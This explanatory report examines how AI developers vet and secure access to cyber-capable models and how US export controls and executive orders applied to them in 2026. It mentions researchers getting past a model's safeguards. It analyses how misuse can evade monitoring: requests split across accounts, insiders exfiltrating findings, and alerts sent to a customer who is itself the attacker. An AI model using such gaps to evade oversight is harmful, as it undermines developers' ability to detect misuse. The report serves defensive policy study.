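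Specialized Access is the only tier for which a government helps vet each applicant. Anthropic says it examines every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government", and that running a power grid isn't enough to qualify. Testing such systems must be the team's job, and the team must explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. A government may have information that the company lacks. For example, it may know that a firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, or be able to confirm that an applicant has permission to attack a bank transfer network. The published terms don't say which agencies take part or whether they can veto an applicant. A European team that tests a European grid would presumably have to accept an American review of its work, which some governments may not like.

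### A bug hunter and a small testing firm apply

Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in Parcel works alone and lives on the rewards that software makers pay for reports of flaws. To get Defense Access from Anthropic, she needs a paid account, an original passport or similar document, and a phone, because Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. She also describes her work and accepts the terms. If all goes well, she gets access about two days later. Anthropic counts independent bug hunting as internal use, so she can look for flaws in other companies' products without further permission, as long as she follows its rules.

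She can then ask Mythos to help confirm that Parcel's crash is a real vulnerability, but developing a full exploit falls under Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. This limits honest work, because a crash can turn out to be something much worse, as F5 discovered. She would have to write the exploit by hand, or report the crash and leave the rest to Parcel's maker.

At OpenAI, she applies for Daybreak Blue. She must be an adult with an eligible paid plan, secure her account with a hardware key, and pass an identity check. Daybreak isn't available in every region. If OpenAI approves her, she can use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but the Astra models will have the same safeguards for her as for everyone else. OpenAI says some individuals have Red access as an exception, but she can't apply for it.

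If OpenAI rejects an applicant, its support staff can't overrule the decision or tell the applicant what the checks found, according to OpenAI's help pages. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and encourages them to provide stronger evidence. Withholding the reasons for a rejection makes it harder for impostors to learn which false claims to improve, but it also leaves honest applicants unsure why they were rejected.

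The testing firm has six employees and has existed for three years. Parcel's maker hires it to attack the file-transfer program before each release. The maker can't get Red Team Access on the firm's behalf, because Anthropic wants outside testers to apply themselves. The firm can qualify with one item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. If it has none of these, it must show all of the following:

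- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in attack techniques
- a client reference, contract or test report from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed

The firm must also attest to security controls, including background checks on staff. Anthropic aims to answer in two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits.

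The firm makes its money by working on clients' systems, but Red Team approval covers only work on its own. To test Parcel for its maker, the firm needs a second approval as a "managed service", which takes about another week. It must name a company officer who takes responsibility, and its own staff must operate the model. Parcel's maker may see only finished reports that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet consider applications for products in which customers type their own requests to Mythos.

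OpenAI's rules would suit the firm better in one respect, because Daybreak users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. But OpenAI also restricts the scheme to internal use and forbids extending it to customers. This makes it less clear whether the firm could use Daybreak on a paid contract, so it should ask OpenAI first. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that brings its security models into other companies' products and services, but a small firm would be competing with much bigger security companies for a place.

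### What each check proves

A passport and a live selfie are fairly good evidence of identity. Requiring them makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts under false names, as the companies accused of distilling Claude did. But they don't show who the person works for. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager, could have passed both checks under his real name.

A company can easily exist legally without being honest. Its registration number shows only that a government has it on file, and a front company, like those of the Hainan professor, can have one too. Requiring a year's registration keeps out a company formed last week, but an intelligence service can form one now and wait out the year.

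Anthropic improves on this by asking for evidence it can check itself, such as an entry in a public registry or a certificate on the issuer's own site. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This rule would have caused some trouble for the North Korean hackers behind the fake company SecuriElite, but less for the Chinese contractor i-Soon, which was a real company with real clients. Claude's unavailability in China would have been a bigger obstacle for i-Soon than most of the application requirements.

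Proof of competence is an odd safety measure, because skilled attackers have it too. Cyber Kunlun's researchers, for example, could show many credits for finding flaws, although their company has promised vulnerabilities to Chinese intelligence. A credit shows that someone could use the model effectively. It may be weaker evidence of skill than it was two years ago, since the applicant might have found the flaw by asking an AI model.

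The competence requirement still keeps out people with no training, whose abilities a strong model may change most, as the overnight exploit by Anthropic's engineers suggests. It prevents ordinary criminals from using the model to make up for skills they lack. It does much less to limit a state hacking unit, which can already write such exploits but would like to write many more.

No document can prove good intent, so the best available evidence is a record of honest work and something to lose. An accredited firm that attacked a stranger's network would risk prosecution and the loss of its accreditation and customers, so its promise to test only with permission is more credible than a newcomer's. This is probably the best argument for limiting the stronger tiers to organisations, but the person who misuses the model may not be the one who signed. Anthropic checks the organisation and the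 person who applies, and for a team of up to 75 it relies on the employer's own background checks. On its smaller business plans, Defense Access applies to every user as soon as the company is approved.

Approving more people also makes it more likely that some of them work for attackers. Anthropic could get to know 50 Glasswing partners quite well. But if it approved 200,000 applicants, in line with its June estimate of the need, and one in 10,000 worked for an attacker, it would give 20 such people a less restricted model, probably without seeing anything wrong in their applications. A two-day review leaves time to compare names and documents but hardly any to investigate a person. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring users after approving them, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at any time.

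### Approvals that OpenAI took back

Vetting can also fail because of faults in the process itself. According to a help page from mid-November 2026, OpenAI had corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. OpenAI called the fault its own error and apologised. It asked the users to reapply under its current requirements and warned that approval was not guaranteed.

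OpenAI has not said how many people lost access, when the fault began or exactly what it was. Since the company revoked approvals, the fault most likely let some applicants through without a proper check. Nothing public suggests that any of them misused the models. The harm was probably small, because they had only Blue approval, which hardly changed how GPT-5.6 Sol responded to the most dangerous requests in OpenAI's August test.

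The same fault in the process for Daybreak Red would have been much more serious. A fault in an automated check can let in every applicant until someone notices, whereas a reviewer who misjudges one application lets in one impostor. OpenAI could close the accounts, but the honest users had to stop work and prove who they were again.

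## Keeping approved access from being stolen, shared or misused

In this hypothetical example, a developer receives 10,000 applications for a model with fewer cyber safeguards, and 100 of the applicants want it for attacks. Vetting stops 90 of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 honest applicants, so the developer approves ten malicious users and 9,405 legitimate ones. If thieves then take over 0.5% of the legitimate accounts in a year, they gain about 47 accounts, nearly five times the number of malicious users who passed vetting.

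Vetting matters more if a larger share of applicants is malicious. If 10% are, 100 attackers get through, and thieves take about 43 of the 8,550 legitimate accounts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its real figures. Counting accounts also ignores how long attackers keep them. A thief may be shut out within days, while an impostor can stay for as long as the requests look normal. Stricter vetting still does nothing about stolen accounts.

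### What approved users must set up

Both companies therefore attach security conditions to approval. The table lists the conditions they had published by the start of December 2026. OpenAI handles organisations' security setup separately and has published little about it.

| Access | Signing in | Credentials for software | Devices, network and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access, before 15 December 2026 | Any multi-factor authentication | API keys that expire within seven days | None listed |
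| Anthropic Defense Access, from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | No API keys | None listed |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, accounts on the company's own domain | Probably no API keys (see below) | Devices the organisation controls, outbound network controls, background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on | As for Red Team Access | As for Red Team Access, plus managed devices with malware protection |
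| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, individuals | Two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key (existing users had until 1 October 2026) | None listed | None listed |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Not published | API key from an approved project | Approved network addresses |

Anthropic enforces some of these conditions by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. For background checks and company devices, it relies on the customer's statement that they are in place. Anthropic said in October that organisations that joined its earlier programmes kept their old security terms for the models they were already using.

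### Stopping a thief from signing in

Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, often a six-digit code from a phone. The code stops a thief who has only the password, but not one who sends the user to a convincing fake login page, collects both the password and the code, and types them into the real site a few seconds later.

A physical security key, a small device that stores a secret and never reveals it, prevents phishing through fake login pages. When the user signs in, the key signs a message tied to the website's address. A fake page has a different address, so the signature it collects doesn't work on the real site. Cloudflare, which sells login security, says that Google eliminated successful phishing of its employees by issuing these keys. Cloudflare also gave keys to its own staff, but its login provider still let them sign in with a weaker method, which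 a thief could have used instead.

OpenAI has tried to avoid that weakness for individual users. Both of a user's sign-in methods must be secure, and at least one must be a physical key whose secret nobody can copy to another device. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count as one. OpenAI checks the key's model when the user registers it and refuses some models. Anthropic's term, "phishing-resistant", is looser and would normally include passkeys on phones.

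A thief can also contact customer support and pretend to be a locked-out user. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the password or add a new sign-in method on these accounts. A user who has lost every key needs a recovery key saved in advance, and then has to wait 48 hours. The wait gives the real owner time to notice if someone else has started the recovery. A user who has lost the recovery keys too may never get the account back.

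Security keys don't stop malware from using a session that is already open, so Anthropic also requires organisations in its two higher tiers to control the devices their staff use. An employer can keep these devices updated and inspect them after an incident, which it usually can't do with an employee's home computer.

Specialized Access also requires malware protection on the devices. This will be awkward for some researchers, because security software tends to delete the exploits they are studying. The obvious solution is to handle exploits on a second computer that has no access to the AI account, which is the kind of separation Weidemann recommended.

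### Replacing API keys

A program that sends requests to a model unattended can't tap a physical security key, so it has traditionally used an API key, with no second check. People leave API keys in shared code and old settings files, where thieves find them months later.

A seven-day limit makes those forgotten keys useless but does little against the theft of a key that is still valid. A key stolen at a random moment in its seven days works for another three and a half days on average. At the pace of the attacker in Google's November report, that would be enough time for more than five million requests.

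The change on 15 December removes the lasting key altogether. Anthropic recommends that customers move to a system in which each program proves its identity every time it needs access, described in Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*. Suppose the six-person testing firm from the previous section scans Parcel every night from a rented cloud server:

1. The server gets a signed statement of its identity from the cloud company.
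2. It sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and compares the details with rules the firm has set.
3. Anthropic returns an access token that works only for a short time and only with the permissions the firm chose.

Nobody at the firm has to store a lasting secret, so none can leak through an old laptop or a careless upload. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* explains that each program also has its own entry in the firm's logs, whereas programs that share a key are hard to tell apart. However, an intruder who controls the server can keep requesting new tokens until the firm notices. The system would therefore protect better against people who collect leaked keys than against someone who has broken into the firm's cloud account.

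Anthropic contradicts itself about API keys in the two higher tiers. Its application checklist requires these organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, while its setup instructions require them to turn API keys off. The setup instructions are probably right. Anthropic gave only Defense Access until the December deadline to give up API keys, which makes sense if the stricter tiers never had a grace period. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* provides weaker support, because its advice for failed logins covers single sign-on sessions and short-lived tokens but not API keys. The seven-day rule may be out of date, or it may apply to keys that the organisation uses for other work.

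OpenAI still uses API keys in Daybreak. A customer needs a key from a project that OpenAI has approved, and OpenAI's public instructions don't mention an expiry date for the key. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from network addresses it has approved for the customer, so a reseller who buys a stolen key can't use it from another network. Anthropic offers a similar check to companies on its Enterprise plan, and *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* says the check covers every authenticated request.

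An address list doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the victim's network, because the attacker's requests come from an approved address. It also suits organisations much better than individuals. A bug hunter who works from home, trains and hotels would have to get new addresses approved every few days, or send all her traffic through one fixed connection.

Anthropic requires "outbound network controls" for its higher tiers. Such controls normally restrict where an organisation's own computers can connect. They can stop malware from sending stolen findings to its operators and keep an AI agent from attacking a system that nobody asked it to test.

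### Keeping the group small

Seat limits reduce the number of accounts thieves can target. At the hypothetical theft rate of 0.5% a year, a company with 2,000 approved users would lose ten accounts a year, while one with 75, the limit for Red Team Access, would lose about one every three years. But the outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April needed only one contractor's credentials.

Under the rules for Anthropic's two higher tiers, a company can give seats only to people on the team named in its application. Every administrator of the company's account also takes up a seat, even if they never use the model. If the company exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access to the programme until it is back under the limit. This gives companies a strong incentive to count carefully, but adding one administrator too many could cut off a whole team in the middle of a test.

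Employers' background checks can reveal a criminal record, a false identity or sometimes serious debts. They are useful against someone who has stolen, shared or misused access before, but they would not have identified Peter Williams at Trenchant as a risk.

A workspace, or "project" at OpenAI, is an area of a company's account with its own users and credentials. Neither company lets API customers turn on reduced safeguards in the default workspace. If the testing firm also runs a chatbot on its website and keeps it in a different workspace from the security team, a stranger who steals the chatbot's credentials gets ordinary Claude instead of the less restricted model. OpenAI also doesn't reduce safeguards automatically after approval. An administrator has to enable the reduced safeguards for particular people or projects, and a user of its coding app then turns them on for a request.

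Anthropic's Team plan doesn't allow this separation, so the firm would have to buy a different plan or open a second organisation to keep its salespeople out.

### Bans on resale and on serving customers

An approved company could sell other people the use of its access, and the developer would then know nothing about the actual users. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access, passing on outsiders' requests or building Daybreak into a product for others. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service and can remove a company that serves customers without approval.

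Anthropic's conditions depend on how much control the customer would have. In October it accepted applications for managed services but not yet for products that customers operate themselves. By December it accepted applications for defensive products in which the customer can't direct the model or see its raw output, provided that the company accepts Anthropic's required data retention. A Parcel customer might use such a product to check whether a suspicious file is malware, but couldn't ask it to write an exploit.

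Bans like these work best against honest companies that might otherwise be careless. A dishonest company can enter a stranger's request and send back the answer, and to the developer this looks like the company's own work. Large-scale resale is easier to detect because the requests vary in language, time of day and subject in ways that a six-person firm's would not.

Some companies might pass on what they learn because a government makes them. Under China's 2021 reporting rule, for example, a supplier could keep its account secure and still have to tell the government about a flaw the model found in its product. Anthropic says it considers the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel a company to provide access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

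### What monitoring can see

Filters can check each request as it arrives, but they may need other requests for context. Suppose attackers spread their work on Parcel over 20 accounts. They use one to ask how the program reads file labels, another to request a test with very long names, and a third to ask why a crash happens only sometimes. Any of these requests could come from an ordinary programmer, but someone who can see that all three concern the same code and came in the same week has good reason to suspect that one team is building an exploit.

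A record of past use also helps identify theft. If a bank's account has been used for months to handle malware reports during office hours, and is then used for a night to search the code of a firewall the bank doesn't own, the change is suspicious even if each request is allowed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company has seen misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

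Zero data retention prevents both kinds of comparison because the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers, so it has no earlier requests to compare with a new one. Banks, hospitals and law firms often need this arrangement because they have promised their own clients confidentiality. Security teams have another reason to want it, since their conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. A provider that stored thousands of such conversations would hold a collection much like the one hackers stole from F5.

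Anthropic initially chose monitoring. Under its April 2026 application form, *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with zero data retention weren't eligible for fewer blocks on cyber requests. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days for all its Mythos-class models, including the restricted Fable versions, on every platform.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives spying and extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Under its rules, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data.

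Keeping conversations for thirty days gives Anthropic enough time to notice a reseller with heavy traffic or a thief who works quickly, but it is less useful against a spy who asks only a few questions a month. The thirty-day limit also hinders investigations after an attack. If somebody uses a Parcel exploit in June that the model helped write in January, Anthropic will already have deleted the conversation unless it was flagged at the time.

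### Two ways to monitor without reading

OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system that compares requests over time without letting the provider's staff read them. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Both companies accept this and have changed who holds that information.

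OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Prompts and answers stay on computers that the customer controls, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer keeps the keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can act against the account on that basis, and the customer may then send OpenAI the conversation to show that the work was legitimate.

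Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. OpenAI now requires it for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, but The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that those plans never had zero data retention.

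Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems check a moving window of recent traffic. The systems look for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, including attempts to develop attack tools. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage.

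The main difference appears when the customer is the attacker. If a foreign intelligence service set up a front company and got it approved, an alert sent only to that company would merely warn the spies to be more careful. OpenAI would at least learn that something serious had happened and could suspend the account. Anthropic can reduce the danger by choosing carefully which customers may use its system, and its filters still block forbidden requests as they arrive.

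Sending the alert to the customer works better when somebody has stolen an account. OpenAI learns little from an alert labelled "exploit development, high severity" about a testing firm, because the firm develops exploits for a living. The firm can ask the employee whether she was working that night. But someone there has to read the alert and ask, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns regulated firms that they must now staff this queue of alerts themselves. A large bank has people on duty at all hours, but the six-person firm may not look at the alert until Monday.

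Gogia thinks OpenAI's design is workable and that the hard part is verification. A company whose account OpenAI suspends has to find the reason in its own records, and a regulator has to trust that the automated system raises the right alerts. He also says that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

Anthropic planned to make its system broadly available in the autumn, but on 2 December it still described general availability as yet to come. Until then, organisations it has exempted from retention can use even the less restricted models with zero data retention for internal work. On Amazon's Bedrock service, only exempt organisations can join the programme, because Bedrock can't yet let people review automated flags. Anthropic therefore can't compare requests over time for some of its approved users. These users are probably large, well-known companies, so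 they are unlikely to be fronts for attackers, but their accounts could still be stolen.

### Taking access back

A developer or employer can withdraw access at several levels, by letting a token expire, removing one person from a workspace, moving a company to a lower tier or ending the company's approval. Narrower measures harm fewer honest users, so it makes sense to try them first when one account in a team of 75 looks stolen. If the company itself seems to be lying, only ending its approval is enough.

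Individuals can automatically lose Daybreak approval if they turn off OpenAI's extra account security or remove their last physical key. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT account and old conversations, but to regain approval they have to prove their identity again, and OpenAI doesn't promise to approve them. This rule matters because a thief who got into an account would probably want to replace the owner's sign-in methods with weaker ones.

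Withdrawing access has to be quick to be much use, because a strong model can produce a working exploit overnight. An employer who reads an alert the next morning may be too late to stop the first exploit, but still in time to prevent more. Closing the account does nothing about findings the thief has already copied. The employer should therefore also work out what the thief saw and tell the makers of the affected software, so that they can fix the flaws before the thief exploits them. With zero data retention, this is possible only if the customer has kept its own records.

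### An approved employee who carries results out

None of these controls would catch a careful insider. Suppose an employee of the testing firm asks Mythos to find flaws in Parcel, as her job requires. She signs in with her physical key on a company computer, from the office, and requests only work that the firm's contract with Parcel's maker allows. The model finds five flaws. She reports four and photographs the description of the fifth with her phone. Anthropic sees only a customer doing approved work and has nothing in its records to flag.

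She could sell the fifth flaw to a broker or give it to a foreign government. She doesn't need a finished exploit, since a buyer with an open-weight model or a few skilled people could write one from her description. Her employer has a better chance of noticing than Anthropic does. If the model's findings go automatically into a list that a second person reviews, the fifth flaw will be on that list whether or not she reports it, and Parcel's maker will fix it. She could still sell it, but a buyer would have less time to use it.

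A developer also has trouble telling whether a test is authorised. Anthropic requires in-house attack teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a tester's requests to the model look the same without that approval. A tester attacking a former employer's server may use the same tools and prompts as on a paid job. The developer will usually learn of the attack only if the former employer notices it and traces it to the tester.

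## Government controls on exploits and AI models

If the testing firm's employee sells the fifth Parcel flaw, Anthropic can close her account. A government can also search her home, charge her with a crime and forbid banks to handle the payment. It can stop a whole industry from selling something abroad, and it may know from its spies that a seemingly ordinary customer works for a foreign army. The American sanctions on Operation Zero used some of these powers against a broker. Export law covers much more, and in June 2026 the US government used it for the first time to cut off access to an AI model.

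### Export rules for hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including Russia but not China, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In 2013 it added items connected with "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a device's protections to take data or run someone else's commands. A Parcel exploit would fit that description. The new items were the systems that create, deliver and direct such software, like those Hacking Team sold to governments, and the "technology" (in export law, know-how) for developing it. Exploits themselves were not added to the list.

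Researchers objected mainly to the control on know-how. Suppose the woman who found the flaw in Parcel lives in Ohio and Parcel's maker is in Germany. To convince the maker that the crash is serious, she has to explain how someone could build an exploit from it. Under a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in May 2015, her explanation could have counted as controlled technology. She would then have needed a licence to email it, and Parcel's users would have stayed exposed while she waited. The proposal (Federal Register, 2015) also asked applicants for a letter about the technical capabilities of what they were exporting.

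BIS received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the rule covered far more than the government intended, burdened legitimate business and could cripple security research, according to the agency's history of the rule in the Federal Register (2022). The United States dropped the proposal and renegotiated with the other countries. In December 2017 the group published a narrower text, which exempts know-how that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

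The American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. A broad exception lets companies export the listed items to most countries without a licence. The exception doesn't cover most sales to the governments of countries that the US lists as a concern, including China and Russia. It also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* confirms that intrusion software is still not controlled.

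The rule probably affects few sales. Of the 980 shipments American exporters made in 2020 in the categories that BIS already controlled, only 120, worth $1.9 million, went to countries where the exception would not have applied. One company complained that it would have to check whether each foreign bug hunter worked for a government before talking to them. BIS kept that requirement because it wanted to stop people acting for such governments.

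Export rules restrain sellers who obey the law, but they did not stop Williams, the Trenchant manager, who smuggled code out on a portable drive without applying for a licence. Each Wassenaar member also decides for itself which exports to allow, so Russia's membership has not stopped Operation Zero from trading there.

### The executive order of 2 June

The Trump administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but Mythos Preview led it to take a closer interest in them. On 2 June 2026 the president signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order directing the security agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

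The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. A developer could ask whether an unfinished model qualified, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would then choose those partners together. Partners would normally get a model before the public, so the government could have it for well over a month before general release. The order said that nothing in this part authorised a compulsory licensing system.

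Another part of the order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies could coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they found and decide which patches mattered most. This could save much duplicated work. It would also give officials another collection of unfixed flaws, and the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, is helping to set it up. Companies join voluntarily, unlike suppliers under China's reporting rule.

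### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick was worried that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Reuters, which obtained the letter and is cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

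The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters like this, usually to tell a chip company that it needs a licence to deal with a particular Chinese buyer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It applied to every foreigner, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

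American customers could legally keep using both models, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but these don't distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American one. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one API key may serve a whole department or, like the furniture shop's, thousands of strangers on a website. Anthropic would have had to collect and check documents from an enormous number of people, and until it finished, serving any request might have broken the law.

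Only a few approved organisations used Mythos 5, so checking them would have been more feasible. But those organisations employ foreigners, and Anthropic did not know which of their staff were American.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who someone works for. The letter would have stopped a Dutch engineer at an American hospital, but not an American who sold exploits to a Russian broker. The 2021 export rule comes closer to addressing this concern because it depends on whether a buyer is acting for a particular government.

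| 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | US organisations that the government had approved, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The general public | The approved US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed the other partners |

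Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said that other companies' public models could do what had alarmed officials. It argued that no developer could release anything if such a narrow failure was enough for a recall. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to its product, but the government published no evidence to the contrary, and after two and a half weeks it allowed the same model to return with an improved filter.

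Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, subject to conditions that *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) describes as negotiated. Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious failures, and staff and computing power for joint research.

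The new filter blocked the behaviour in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic admitted the filter also blocked customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

At least one part of the directive's legal basis was weak. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, identifies two powers cited in the first letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

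Both powers concern exports, but a customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model. BIS had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS didn't already have it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that a model's future answers don't exist yet, so nobody can have released them to a foreigner. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Lutnick had stretched laws on transferring technology to cover using it.

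Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Because the case was pending when Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, the government can still threaten other developers with the same kind of letter.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to use the same law. BIS could publish an entry in its holding category for newly controlled technologies, specifying which capabilities make a model subject to the controls. All developers would then know the threshold in advance.

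### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reports that the company held back at the White House's request. OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

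No law required OpenAI to agree, but the government had just taken a competitor's two best models off the market, so refusing would have been risky. Critics on the right and left agree that companies have little real choice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that the order of 2 June in practice created an involuntary system of approval. Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only.

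The request did have advantages over the June directive. It came before the launch, so no customer had to stop work mid-project, and approved defenders had the model for 12 days before the administration cleared it for everyone else.

### The testing framework and the Accord

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce the important ones, according to The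 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may still share a model with a foreign government. The public may also learn less about what the models can do, because in June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Some of the testing body's results have come out since, such as its findings on China's Kimi K3.

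The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI) is more open but less demanding. Trump published it on 29 September with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord also covers protection against unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

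The Accord had no deadlines until December. The six companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the deadlines concerns who may use a model. An auditor could usefully check whether a developer vets applicants and withdraws access as it claims to, but the published commitments don't include such a check.

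### Intelligence and legal force

The best argument for giving governments a say in access is that they know things about attackers that companies don't. This is presumably why the US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access. An agency already watching the Chinese group that Anthropic found in 2025 might have recognised the group's accounts sooner.

It is harder to say whether secret knowledge of this kind lay behind the June directive. Mayer Brown doubts the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported capabilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis. But Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials have not publicly described any attempt by a foreign intelligence service to use Fable.

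Governments can also compel developers to hold back dangerous models. A developer that does so voluntarily may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while a legal rule can bind both. Governments can punish attackers too, and the order of 2 June directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution is a real threat to someone like Williams, but a much smaller one to an officer in Pyongyang.

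Even the people who objected most strongly in June want the government to have some of this power. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. Conner writes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The main dispute is therefore over who sets the rules and who can challenge a decision.

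### Secret rules

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government was using an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" to decide what to approve, PYMNTS reported. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed.

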